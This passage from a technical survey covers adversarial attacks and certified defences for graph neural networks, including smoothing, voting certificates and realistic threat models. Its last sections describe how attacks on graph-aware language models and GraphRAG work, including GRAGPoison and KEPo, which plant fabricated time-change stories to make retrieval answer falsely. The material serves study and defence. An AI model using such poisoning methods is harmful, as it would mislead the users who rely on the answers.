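RUNG's designers tested it themselves, using PGD. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found that, for single nodes, PGD was usually weaker than a greedy search that tries every flip. That difference could matter here. A neighbour beyond the cut-off has no influence, so the gradient may give little information about what a link to it could do in combination with others. RUNG's results are promising but need independent testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

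### Detecting false links

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed GOOD-AT, which trains a detector on false links and so also avoids relying on one hand-picked property. They object to ordinary adversarial training because an attack may change a node's surroundings so much that its true class changes, while the model is still trained on the old label. Limiting the changes to each node, as LR-BCD does, reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

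GOOD-AT trains a GCN on the clean graph, runs PGD against it several times, and treats the edges PGD adds or removes as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data in the original graph. For each run, it trains a small network as a detector to tell these edges from the originals, using the features and GCN outputs of each edge's two nodes. It then deletes every edge in a new graph that at least one detector flags. Requiring only one flag makes evasion harder but increases false alarms. If ten detectors each flagged 1% of genuine edges independently, GOOD-AT would delete almost 10% of them.

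Li and colleagues attacked GOOD-AT in two ways. One attack used only edges that the detectors would accept, and the other added the detectors' output to PGD's loss. Both reduced GOOD-AT's robustness, but adapting to the detectors made the attacks much weaker in general, and they could fail even against an undefended GCN. The researchers conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because the most harmful edges are also the easiest to recognise.

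PGD's failure against an undefended GCN may mean that every harmful edge is detectable, or only that PGD could not find the harmful edges that escape detection once the detectors restricted its search. Image detectors and similarity checks on injected nodes had both failed once attackers prepared for them, so researchers who did not design the defence need to test the trade-off.

*GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses GOOD-AT's detectors to protect graph models that a developer adapts to a new task through prompts, which are small learned additions to the node features. The model's weights stay fixed. The detectors find nodes attached to suspicious edges, and these nodes get a separate prompt. Other prompts go to nodes with few links and to nodes that differ from their neighbours. Song and colleagues report better resistance to both ordinary and adaptive attacks, again in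 their own tests.

### Newer training methods

Adaptive testing is still far from universal. *RGDM* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which researchers alter the graph before applying the defence. RGDM generates additional graph structures to help train an existing defence, SG-GSR, so the paper also applies Metattack to the final augmented graph. RGDM still improved SG-GSR's accuracy, but the paper notes that the result covers only these attacks at one fixed budget.

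Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, build on the inductive approach of Gosch and colleagues. They noticed that attacks strengthen certain patterns in the adjacency matrix, as measured by a sum of singular values. During training, they search for altered graphs that raise both this sum and the model's loss. SVD-GCN had used a similar regularity as a filter, which an attacker could bypass. Liu and colleagues use theirs only to choose training examples, so the finished network does not depend on false links having that property. In tests on seven datasets, they report higher accuracy than earlier adversarial training, both without an attack and under PR-BCD and LR-BCD.

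These methods all deal with changes to links. Of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only SVD-GCN also tried to protect the node features. In their preliminary tests, it did not make a GCN considerably more robust even to feature attacks that were not designed to get around it. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) addresses this gap with an explicit formula for an attack on a simplified GCN. The attack changes every node's features in the same direction, the one that the network's weights amplify most, by an amount proportional to √d, where d is the node's number of links, including its link to itself.

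Mafi and colleagues' training method, SepAT, makes the network's output more stable in the direction that its weights amplify most. On Cora and Citeseer, it recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost to the attack, but this was the same attack from which they had derived the training. An attacker who knew about the training could try the direction that the weights amplify second most.

### Graph transformers

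Graph transformers usually let every node draw information from every other node, not only from its neighbours. They therefore need separate data on each node's position in the graph, such as its number of links or the length of the shortest path between it and another node. These quantities change in jumps when an edge appears or disappears, so PGD and PR-BCD can't attack such models directly. Nobody knew how robust they were until *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced adaptive attacks for five of them.

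Foth and colleagues replaced each jump with a smooth transition during the search. The substitute has to agree exactly with the real model on any real graph, vary continuously between graphs, and require little computation. One of the five models, Graphormer, learns a separate list of numbers for each count of links a node can have. If fractional edges give a node 3.4 links, the substitute mixes the lists for three and four links with weights 0.6 and 0.4. For shortest paths, it treats an edge with probability 0.1 as having length 10. An unlikely edge then barely affects distances, but its influence grows as the attack raises its probability.

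The models were very fragile in some tasks, sometimes more so than ordinary graph networks. On two fake-news detection datasets, an attacker who injected nodes could halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. Foth and colleagues, who had not designed any of the five models they tested, then used their attacks for adversarial training. This made the transformers substantially more robust, and in some cases much more robust than ordinary graph networks that were also adversarially trained. As with GPRGNN, flexibility in how the models combined nodes hurt them under ordinary training but helped once the training included strong attacks.

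## Guarantees by proof for images and graphs, 2018 to 2026

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, including attacks not yet invented. Certificates give a lower bound on the number of robust predictions, while known attacks give an upper bound. If an attack changes the predictions for 40 of 100 nodes and a certificate covers 35 others, between 35 and 60 predictions are robust. The remaining 25 are undecided, since a stronger attack might change some of them and a tighter proof might cover others.

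A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a guarantee.

### Smoothing with random noise

In 2019, exact proofs worked only for fairly small networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this limit by proving robustness for a smoothed classifier built from the network, rather than for the network itself. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer.

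The proof is simplest with two classes. Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of image x to class A. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ, and the proof finds the most that class A's probability could then fall for any network with the same p.

The worst possible network assigns A to the copies that are likely around x but unlikely around x + δ. The ratio of those two likelihoods depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and assigns everything on the near side to A. To leave a share p of the copies on that side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attack, the probability of A is at least

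Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half, so A still wins, whenever

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.64. A change of 0.3 could lower the probability of A to 0.75 at worst, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 0.5. More noise increases the radius only if the network can still recognise the images. If doubling σ to 1 reduces p to 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

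The proof needs no assumptions about the network, so it works for networks of any size. However, it covers only the smoothed classifier, and the network inside may be as fragile as before. The guarantee also has a small chance of being false, because p can't be calculated exactly for a neural network and must be estimated from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, this shows only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet photographs with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

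### Certified accuracy on images

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the figure at 0.5 to 71%, without retraining either model, by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Purification by diffusion uses much the same parts, but it collapsed under adaptive attacks. The guarantee comes from the vote over thousands of noisy copies and the proof about that vote.

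The table shows later results on ImageNet. The first three rows come from Sun and colleagues, who also used a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
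| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| LipNeXt, no random noise | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% | not reported | not reported |

Choosing the noise level for each image provides guarantees over a wider range of radii, but a fixed level of 0.5 does slightly better at every radius up to 1.5. The zero in the first row follows from the sampling limit, which is 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6.

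*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs. If moving the input by some distance can change one class's lead over another by at most that distance, a lead of 0.64 guarantees that the prediction holds within a radius of 0.64. This guarantee has no chance of statistical error and needs only one run of the network. Hu and colleagues scaled the design to two billion parameters, but it remains far less accurate than smoothing at a radius of 1.

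*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method listed. It calculates the effect of the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on how good that approximation is, whereas Cohen and colleagues' guarantee does not rely on one.

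Certified accuracy on images is still far below accuracy against known attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the most robust network on RobustBench withstands the best known attacks within the 8/255 limit on 73.71%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the models differ and smoothing with Gaussian noise was not designed for a limit on each value.

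### Changes to node features

For graphs, Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, measured the attacker's budget by the number of changed features instead of ℓ2 distance. The attacker can make up to Q changes in total across all nodes within two steps of the target, and can change at most 1% of any one node's features. The attacker cannot change links and acts only after training.

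A certificate requires the lowest margin that the attacker can reach. Finding it exactly is hard because the features are discrete and the GCN replaces negative numbers with zero at its hidden layer. Zügner and Günnemann adapted a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter that solves a relaxed problem, in which the attacker has more freedom than a real attacker. Suppose the attacker can set one hidden unit's input anywhere from −1 to 3. At an input of 1, the real output is 1, but the relaxed problem allows any output from 1 to 1.5. The upper limit follows the straight line from 0 at the lowest input to 3 at the highest. The relaxed problem also allows fractional word changes.

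These changes make the problem linear and much easier to solve. If even the relaxed attacker can't push the margin below zero, no real attacker can. The solution also changes each word entirely or not at all, so Zügner and Günnemann could test it as an attack on the real GCN. On Cora-ML with Q = 12, the method certified 54% of nodes and found successful attacks on about a quarter, leaving roughly a fifth undecided.

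They then trained the GCN to keep the relaxed worst-case margin high. The table shows the share of nodes certified at Q = 12 and the accuracy on unlabelled nodes without an attack.

| Graph | Nodes | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 17% | 76% | 67% and 68% |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 54% | 91% | 83% and 83% |
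| PubMed | 19,717 | 15% | 63% | 86% and 86% |

The proof applies to the trained GCN itself, and the robust version lost no accuracy on unlabelled nodes. However, robust training also enforced a margin on these nodes, which include the test nodes, so the results may overstate how many new papers the method could certify. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) later calculated tighter bounds for feature changes in less time.

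### Changes to links

Changing links is harder to analyse because it alters how the network mixes nodes at every layer. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, chose a model that mixes nodes only once. A neural network first scores each node from its own features. The model then averages these scores using weights from personalised PageRank, a random walk that starts at the target node. At each step, the walk follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise returns to the start. A node's weight is the share of time the walk spends there.

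The target's margin is then a weighted sum of the nodes' scores. Suppose the walker spends 50% of the time at the target, whose own score favours the true class by 2 points, 30% at a neighbour whose score favours it by 1, and 20% at a third node whose score favours another class by 3. The margin is 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. If a changed link diverts all the time spent at the neighbour to the third node, the margin falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

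The attacker therefore tries to steer the walker towards hostile nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann treated this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices, in which the walker earns a reward at every node that favours the wrong class. Their algorithm calculates the expected reward from each node, makes the link changes at each node that most increase this reward, and repeats until nothing changes.

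When the only limit is on how many outgoing links can change at each node, this method finds the exact worst case, so every node gets either a certificate or a working attack. For each pair of classes, the same altered graph is the worst one for every target node. A graph with seven classes therefore needs at most 49 runs to cover all its nodes. Adding a limit on the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann used a relaxation that gives only a lower bound on the margin.

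The experiments used graphs of up to 19,717 nodes. In one, the attacker could remove all but one of a node's outgoing links, but could not touch a fixed set of links that kept the graph connected. Robust training increased the share of certified nodes by about 13% and slightly improved the F1 score on Citeseer, from 0.70 to as much as 0.73. The guarantees apply to the trained network, but only if it mixes nodes through PageRank, which the GCN does not.

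### Noise for sparse graphs

Smoothing works with any graph model, but ordinary noise would add too many false links to a sparse graph. Flipping each possible link in Cora with 1% probability would add about 37,000 false links to the 5,429 real ones. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020), Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann used separate probabilities for adding and deleting links. The noise can then delete most real links while adding very few false ones.

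A simplified version, with noise that only deletes links, shows how the guarantee works. Let q be the probability that the noise deletes a given link, and p the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the original class. If the attacker adds r links, the noise removes all of them with probability q^r, and the copy then looks as if no attack had taken place. The original class therefore still wins if

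p·q^r > 1/2

If the attacker deletes r links, the noise would have deleted the same links anyway in a share q^r of the original copies. Even if all the model's errors fall among those copies, the original class wins if

(1 − p)/q^r < 1/2

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the guarantee covers one added link or three deleted ones. Neither condition depends on the size of the graph. But the model has to classify copies that have lost 60% of their links, which can reduce its accuracy. As with images, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being false.

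### One budget against all nodes

Counting certificates node by node is too pessimistic when an attacker wants to cause errors across the whole graph, because it lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node, even though all the predictions come from one graph. In 2021, Schuchardt and colleagues introduced a collective certificate that counts how many predictions are guaranteed to survive the same set of changes.

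Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, each certified against two feature changes, and an attacker can make six. No node's own certificate covers six changes. But if each change can affect at most ten nodes, six changes can affect nodes at most 60 times in total. A node's prediction can change only if at least three changes affect it, so at most 20 predictions can change and at least 80 are safe. The full method uses the graph's actual neighbourhoods and solves a relaxed optimisation problem to bound how many predictions an attacker could change at once. On Citeseer, it increased the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

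The gain from a collective certificate depends on each change having only local effects, as in a two-layer GCN, whereas personalised PageRank can spread a change across the whole connected graph. A collective certificate also relies on the assumptions of the individual certificates it combines and carries over any chance of error from smoothing.

### Certifying training by vote

Poisoning is harder to certify against because one bad example can affect every weight in a network. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation, developed for images, avoids this by splitting the training data into separate parts and training one model on each. It then predicts the class that gets the most votes from these models.

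Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for class A, 15 for B and 5 for C. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part of the data, so it can change only one vote. The worst change moves a vote from A to B, which closes the gap by two. After seven of these changes A still wins by 23 to 22, but after eight it loses, so the prediction is guaranteed against up to seven poisoned examples. The proof applies to the actual trained models and works for any type of network, provided that training on the same data always gives the same result.

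Splitting the training data into more parts allows a guarantee against more changes but leaves less data for each model. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, report that 1,000 models, each trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images, can certify 50% accuracy against 392 changed labels.

PGNNCert, introduced by Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, applies voting to graphs. It splits the links instead of the nodes, so every model sees all the nodes but only some of the links. It has two ways of doing this:

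- By link: a fixed rule assigns each link to one part. Changing a link can change one vote, but adding a fake account with 20 links can change up to 20.
- By node: each link becomes two one-way links, and all the links that lead out of a node go to the same part. A fake account can then change only one vote however many links it has, but changing an ordinary link can change two.

When PGNNCert splits a graph by link into 50 parts, it can guarantee some node predictions against up to 25 changes. Li and colleagues tested it on graphs of up to 19,717 nodes. Without an attack, its accuracy was 68% on Cora-ML, compared with 73% for a single GCN, and 83–85% on PubMed, compared with 86%. On Citeseer it was no less accurate than the single GCN. Training takes about 50 times as much work, although the models can train in parallel.

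Gosch and colleagues object that PGNNCert's guarantee against link changes has little value. Their version of Cora-ML has 7,981 links, so each of 50 parts gets about 160. The links in one part can connect at most 320 of the graph's 2,810 nodes, which leaves almost nine in ten without a neighbour. Models trained this way hardly use the graph, so they offer little advantage over an MLP, which link changes can't affect. In their tests, PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset. They also argue that its guarantee against feature changes doesn't hold for node classification, since every model sees every node's features.

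### Filling in missing labels and links

Splitting the labels causes a similar problem. Dividing 843 labels among 80 models leaves each model with about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote's accuracy on Cora-ML drops to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

Gosch and colleagues let each model fill in labels and links missing from its part. To add labels, the model spreads the known ones along the links, trains a GCN on the result and adds the GCN's most confident predictions. To add links, it trains a first network and connects nodes that this network confidently assigns to the same class. Each model uses only its own part, plus data that the attacker is assumed unable to alter, so a poisoned item still changes at most one vote.

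In their comparison of network types, this brought accuracy without an attack to around 80% when the certificate covered changed labels, 76% when it covered changed links and 67% when it covered both. The number of parts limits how many changes a certificate can cover, with a maximum of 40 changed labels for 80 parts or 400 changed links for 800. The label certificate worked on a graph of 169,343 papers, but the link certificate was too slow for a graph that large. On the smaller graphs, protecting labels and links together gave almost no guarantee against even one change. None of the certificates covers altered features.

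The link certificate beat an MLP on Cora-ML. With 800 parts, however, each model has only about ten real links, so most of the improvement probably comes from the links the method generates. These connect nodes that seem to belong to the same class, so the method needs a graph in which neighbours usually share a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and 81% of the links in Cora do.

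Nobody yet knows how much stronger the voting models are than their certificates guarantee. Poisoned links designed to damage a single GCN did little harm to 800 voting models, but nobody has developed a poisoning attack tailored to the vote.

### Turning training into a solvable problem

Another kind of certificate analyses training directly, using the same optimality conditions as the 2012 poisoning attack on support vector machines. The neural tangent kernel extends these conditions to a very wide network, whose individual weights hardly change during training. The network's output is then almost linear in its weights, and training behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity:

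k(x, x′) = Σ over weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w)

In the limit of infinite width, training with the hinge loss gives the same classifier as a support vector machine with this kernel. The certificate can therefore replace training with the support vector machine's optimality conditions, using yes-or-no variables to record whether each example has zero weight, full weight or a weight in between. This turns the nested problems of poisoning into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

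Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues developed a certificate of this kind for poisoned node features in 2025. Changing features also changes the kernel, so their method uses bounds on the kernel's entries and may fail to certify some safe predictions. That year, Sabanayagam and colleagues also certified predictions against changed labels. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so this certificate is exact. It either proves that a prediction is safe or finds a set of label changes that alters the prediction.

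Because the method is exact, it works only on very small training sets. An attacker who can change 10% of the labels can choose which ones in 91,390 ways when there are 40 labels, and in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways when there are 843. Gosch, Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 200 training labels, depending on the task. They compared the exact method with their own voting method on a two-class version of Cora-ML.

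| Certified accuracy | 5% of labels changed | 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel certificate | 68.7% (± 6.8) | 32.6% (± 2.0) |
| Voting with added labels | 66.5% (± 17.8) | 36.2% (± 1.4) |

The two methods performed about equally well, although having so few labels put voting at a disadvantage. The exact certificate covers an idealised network of infinite width, and a real network trained on the same labels may behave differently, whereas the voting certificate applies to the models as trained. In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the exact method to larger sets of labelled images, but it lost some clean accuracy and still covered only infinitely wide networks. They also found that voting certificates understated the true limit with few parts but came close to it with many.

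## Which attacker to assume on a graph, 2020 to 2026

Every certificate and attack test assumes an attacker with a particular budget and amount of knowledge. Graph researchers took most of these assumptions from work on spam and images, and some now doubt that they fit graphs. Researchers disagree about whether changes within the usual budgets leave the correct answer unchanged, and about whether tests should use the strongest possible attacker or one with the access a real fraudster would have. Language models that read graphs, or build them from documents, have also made it possible to attack a graph by editing text.

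### When false links change the right answer

Nettack's test on the number of links per node can't ensure that a node's correct label stays the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) that an attacker could rewire a whole graph by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links, without changing any node's number of links.

They therefore generated artificial graphs from a rule they had chosen. Each of 1,000 nodes gets one of two classes at random, then 21 features drawn around the average for its class. Two nodes of the same class are linked with a probability of 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with a probability of 0.15%, which gives roughly the mix of links found in Cora. K is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, so a higher K makes the features more informative. Because they know the rule,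 they can calculate the most likely class of any new node from its features and links, and they treat this class as the right answer.

A link is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each link to a class multiplies the odds that a node belongs to it by 4.2. Suppose a node has three links to its own class and one to the other, and its features favour its own class by 3 to 1. The links favour that class by 4.2², or about 18 to 1, and the features raise this to 53 to 1. If an attacker adds three links to the other class, the links favour the other class by 4.2 to 1, which outweighs the features. A perfect classifier would now change its answer, so a model that also changes its answer has not made a mistake.

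The table shows how often an attack of a given size changes the most likely class.

| False links added to the target | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as it already has | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already has | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

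The last row corresponds to Nettack's standard budget. At K = 1, that budget can change the correct class of almost every node. Features alone classify 68% of nodes correctly in this case, and links raise this to 92%. At K = 5, features alone are 99% accurate, and false links rarely matter. Budgets for a whole graph have the same problem, since an attacker may concentrate the changes on a few nodes.

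Gosch and colleagues count a changed graph as adversarial only if the model was right before the change and its answer changes while the right answer stays the same. They call a model over-robust if it keeps its old answer when the right answer has changed. If an attacker can add ten false links without changing the model's answer, but the right answer changes after seven, about 30% of the model's measured robustness is over-robustness.

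Every graph network tested was over-robust. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the target's number of links, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the right answer changed. That test used a deliberately weak attack, which linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, the figure was still 11.4%.

Label propagation, which spreads known labels along the links, partly remedies over-robustness. A GCN uses labels only during training, so it classifies a new node using the neighbours' features but not their known classes. Adding label propagation to the GCN's predictions reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy, and often also improved resistance to genuine attacks.

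The evidence from real data is less direct, because nobody knows the rule that produced Cora-ML. On that dataset, a GCN typically kept its prediction for a paper with a single link even after the researchers had added more than ten links to papers of one other class. They suspect over-robustness but can't measure it. They also found that models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the ranking accounted for changes in the correct answer, while weak attacks could give a different order. Many earlier comparisons of models under strong attacks may therefore still hold, even if their robustness figures are too high.

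Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the links mean. In the artificial graphs, a node's class is fixed before it has any links, so false links change only the evidence about the class. Similarly, a fraudster who links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a bank would want its model to keep classifying them as one. But Gosch and colleagues give the example of a criminal who takes over an honest user's account. The account's new links are then real evidence of a change, which an over-robust model would miss. A limit on the number of links can't distinguish between these two cases.

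In some applications, the attacker may not need to hide the change. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which develops an attack on credit card fraud detectors, argues that researchers should not require changes to be imperceptible in this setting. Investigators look only at the transactions that the detector scores as most suspicious, so a strange transaction escapes review if its score is low enough.

### What a real attacker can see and change

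Under the usual categories, graph attackers know a lot. Jin and colleagues define even a black-box attacker as one who can see all of the graph's links and features and query the model, and who lacks only the model's parameters and the training labels. A fraudster with a few accounts could rarely see the bank's whole customer network.

The argument for assuming that attackers know even more is the same as for image classifiers. A defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it may fail without warning, as GNNGuard did when Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for it in 2022.

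Other researchers start from a particular crime and ask what the criminal would know. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023) assumes that criminals who run malicious websites know their own domains and internet addresses, but not how the detector links them or which features it uses. They can guess some of this because many detectors build similar links from the same kind of internet address records. The paper hypothesizes that knowing the rest of the graph would not help them much.

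*Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) assumes an attacker who knows the neighbours of one controlled node and can query the model for its scores. The attacker's budget is a total cost instead of a number of links, because some links are harder to change than others. On a social network, for example, following a stranger is easier than getting the stranger to follow back. An attacker allowed a given number of changes could therefore be much weaker in practice than in a test that treats all links as equally easy to change.

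Papers that make the attacker more realistic in one respect often make generous assumptions in another. The attacker in *Structack* (2021) sees no features, labels or model outputs, but sees every link in the graph and can add links between any two nodes, which few account holders could do.

Node injection requires less of the attacker. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) studies gangs that add nodes. A gang might post fake reviews under several names, spread false news through many accounts, or obtain false diagnoses from a cooperating doctor. The gang wants the detector to classify a whole group of its existing nodes as honest. The paper's attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all the new nodes together, so it can give one fake account many links and another only a few. It outperformed earlier node injection attacks on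 five graphs built from real data. In these tests, the gang still knows the original graph and some of its labels, and trains a surrogate model.

These papers all discuss what criminals could do, but none documents the access an attacker had in a real attack on a graph model. They give good reasons to doubt that attackers can edit arbitrary links, but weaker reasons to rely on a detector's design staying secret.

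### A benchmark without fully adaptive attacks

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues used to retest Nettack, published in May 2026, deliberately assumes a practical attacker, who has the training data and labels and can train a surrogate, but doesn't know which model or defence is in use. It compares seven attacks and eight defences on six graphs, in more than 453,000 experiments.

The results depended heavily on choices that earlier papers had treated as details, such as the choice of targets, which most papers copied from Nettack. On three citation networks, the attacks caused undefended models to make errors on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets. Many real networks have far more links per node than Cora, so results from Cora may exaggerate the danger to those networks.

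Attack results also depended on whether the model under attack had been tuned. Developers normally choose settings such as the number of layers by checking accuracy on validation data, but many attack papers use fixed settings. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on PubMed.

The benchmark's simple random attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on citation networks, but it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests against defended models on the same networks. The table shows the errors on PubMed when the attacker changed one link after training.

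| Attack | GCN, no defence | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Nettack | 33.7% | 2.9% |
| PR-BCD | 29.6% | 4.3% |

The GNNGuard figures vary by several points between runs, so the order in that column is uncertain. But Nettack clearly lost most of its advantage. A likely reason is that attacks designed on an undefended surrogate choose the links GNNGuard is built to remove, while a random attack sometimes picks links GNNGuard keeps.

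In tests by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on citation networks, with average error rates of 5% to 6% when the attacker changed one link. This does not necessarily conflict with its poor results in 2022, because the two tests may not measure the same thing. Ngo and colleagues cite the warning by Mujkanovic and colleagues about weak tests, but they left out fully adaptive attacks because they wanted to study attackers and defenders who do not know each other's methods. They did run PR-BCD directly against the defended models and found little difference, but this is a weaker test than redesigning the attack around the defence.

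A defence can also get a perfect score on the benchmark for the wrong reason. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often differ, GNNGuard removed every link. No attack on the links then had any effect, and the error rate was zero. The test counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not penalise a defence for removing the links. The benchmark is useful for predicting what existing attacks would do to a system whose defence is secret, but not for deciding that a defence is safe.

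### Graphs that a language model reads

Some newer systems classify nodes with a language model, using a small network called a projector to turn each node and its surroundings into numerical input for the model. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested two of these systems, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, with attacks from 2018 and 2019. They motivate the work with attackers who control a few bot accounts, but their tests assume an attacker who can see all the data and change 10% of the links.

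Metattack reduced LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 89% to 44% when it changed the graph after training, but only to 79% when it changed the graph before training. By contrast, it harmed a GCN mainly by corrupting the weights. Training LLaGA adjusts only the projector and leaves the language model unchanged, which may limit the damage from changes made before training.

LLaGA also has its own weakness, because it describes every node by a fixed number of neighbours, for example ten, and fills any gaps with placeholders. An attacker can put unrelated, well-connected nodes in those gaps, which reduced accuracy on Cora to 30%. GraphPrompter was generally harder to attack, because it processes each node's text separately and changing links does not affect that text.

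### Poisoning the documents behind a graph

Companies often have a language model look up documents before it answers a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. One version, GraphRAG, uses a language model to extract people, things and the relations between them from the documents. It stores these as a graph, groups related items into communities, summarizes each community, and searches the graph for material relevant to a question. An attacker who can add or edit a document can therefore change the graph without editing the graph directly.

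In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the graph gives some protection against an older attack, PoisonedRAG, which adds short passages stating a false answer to each question. The language model often drops or corrects the false statement while building the graph. The search also favours items with many relations, and an isolated false statement has few.

Their own attack, GRAGPoison, targets a relation on which several questions depend. For example, questions about how to detect the Stuxnet computer worm and how to stop it may both depend on which technique it uses. The attacker uses a language model to infer such shared relations from the questions, then adds text that replaces the real technique with another. The text says that the worm changed on a certain date, so it does not openly contradict the original documents. The attacker also adds passages that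 connect the false technique to other items, so the search is more likely to find it.

The table shows how often each attack caused a wrong answer.

| Subject | PoisonedRAG, ordinary search | PoisonedRAG, GraphRAG | GRAGPoison, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

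GRAGPoison reached a 98% success rate in one test on a smaller version of GraphRAG. Leaving out the story about a change over time lowered the success rate by 18 points on average.

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks GraphRAG with a made-up story that starts from a true fact and leads through a series of dated events to a false one. The attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 73% of the time on average when GraphRAG searched for individual items and relations, and 33% when it compared whole communities by their summaries, where a few false passages carry less weight. Counting only questions that GraphRAG had answered correctly before the attack lowers these figures to 64% and 28%.

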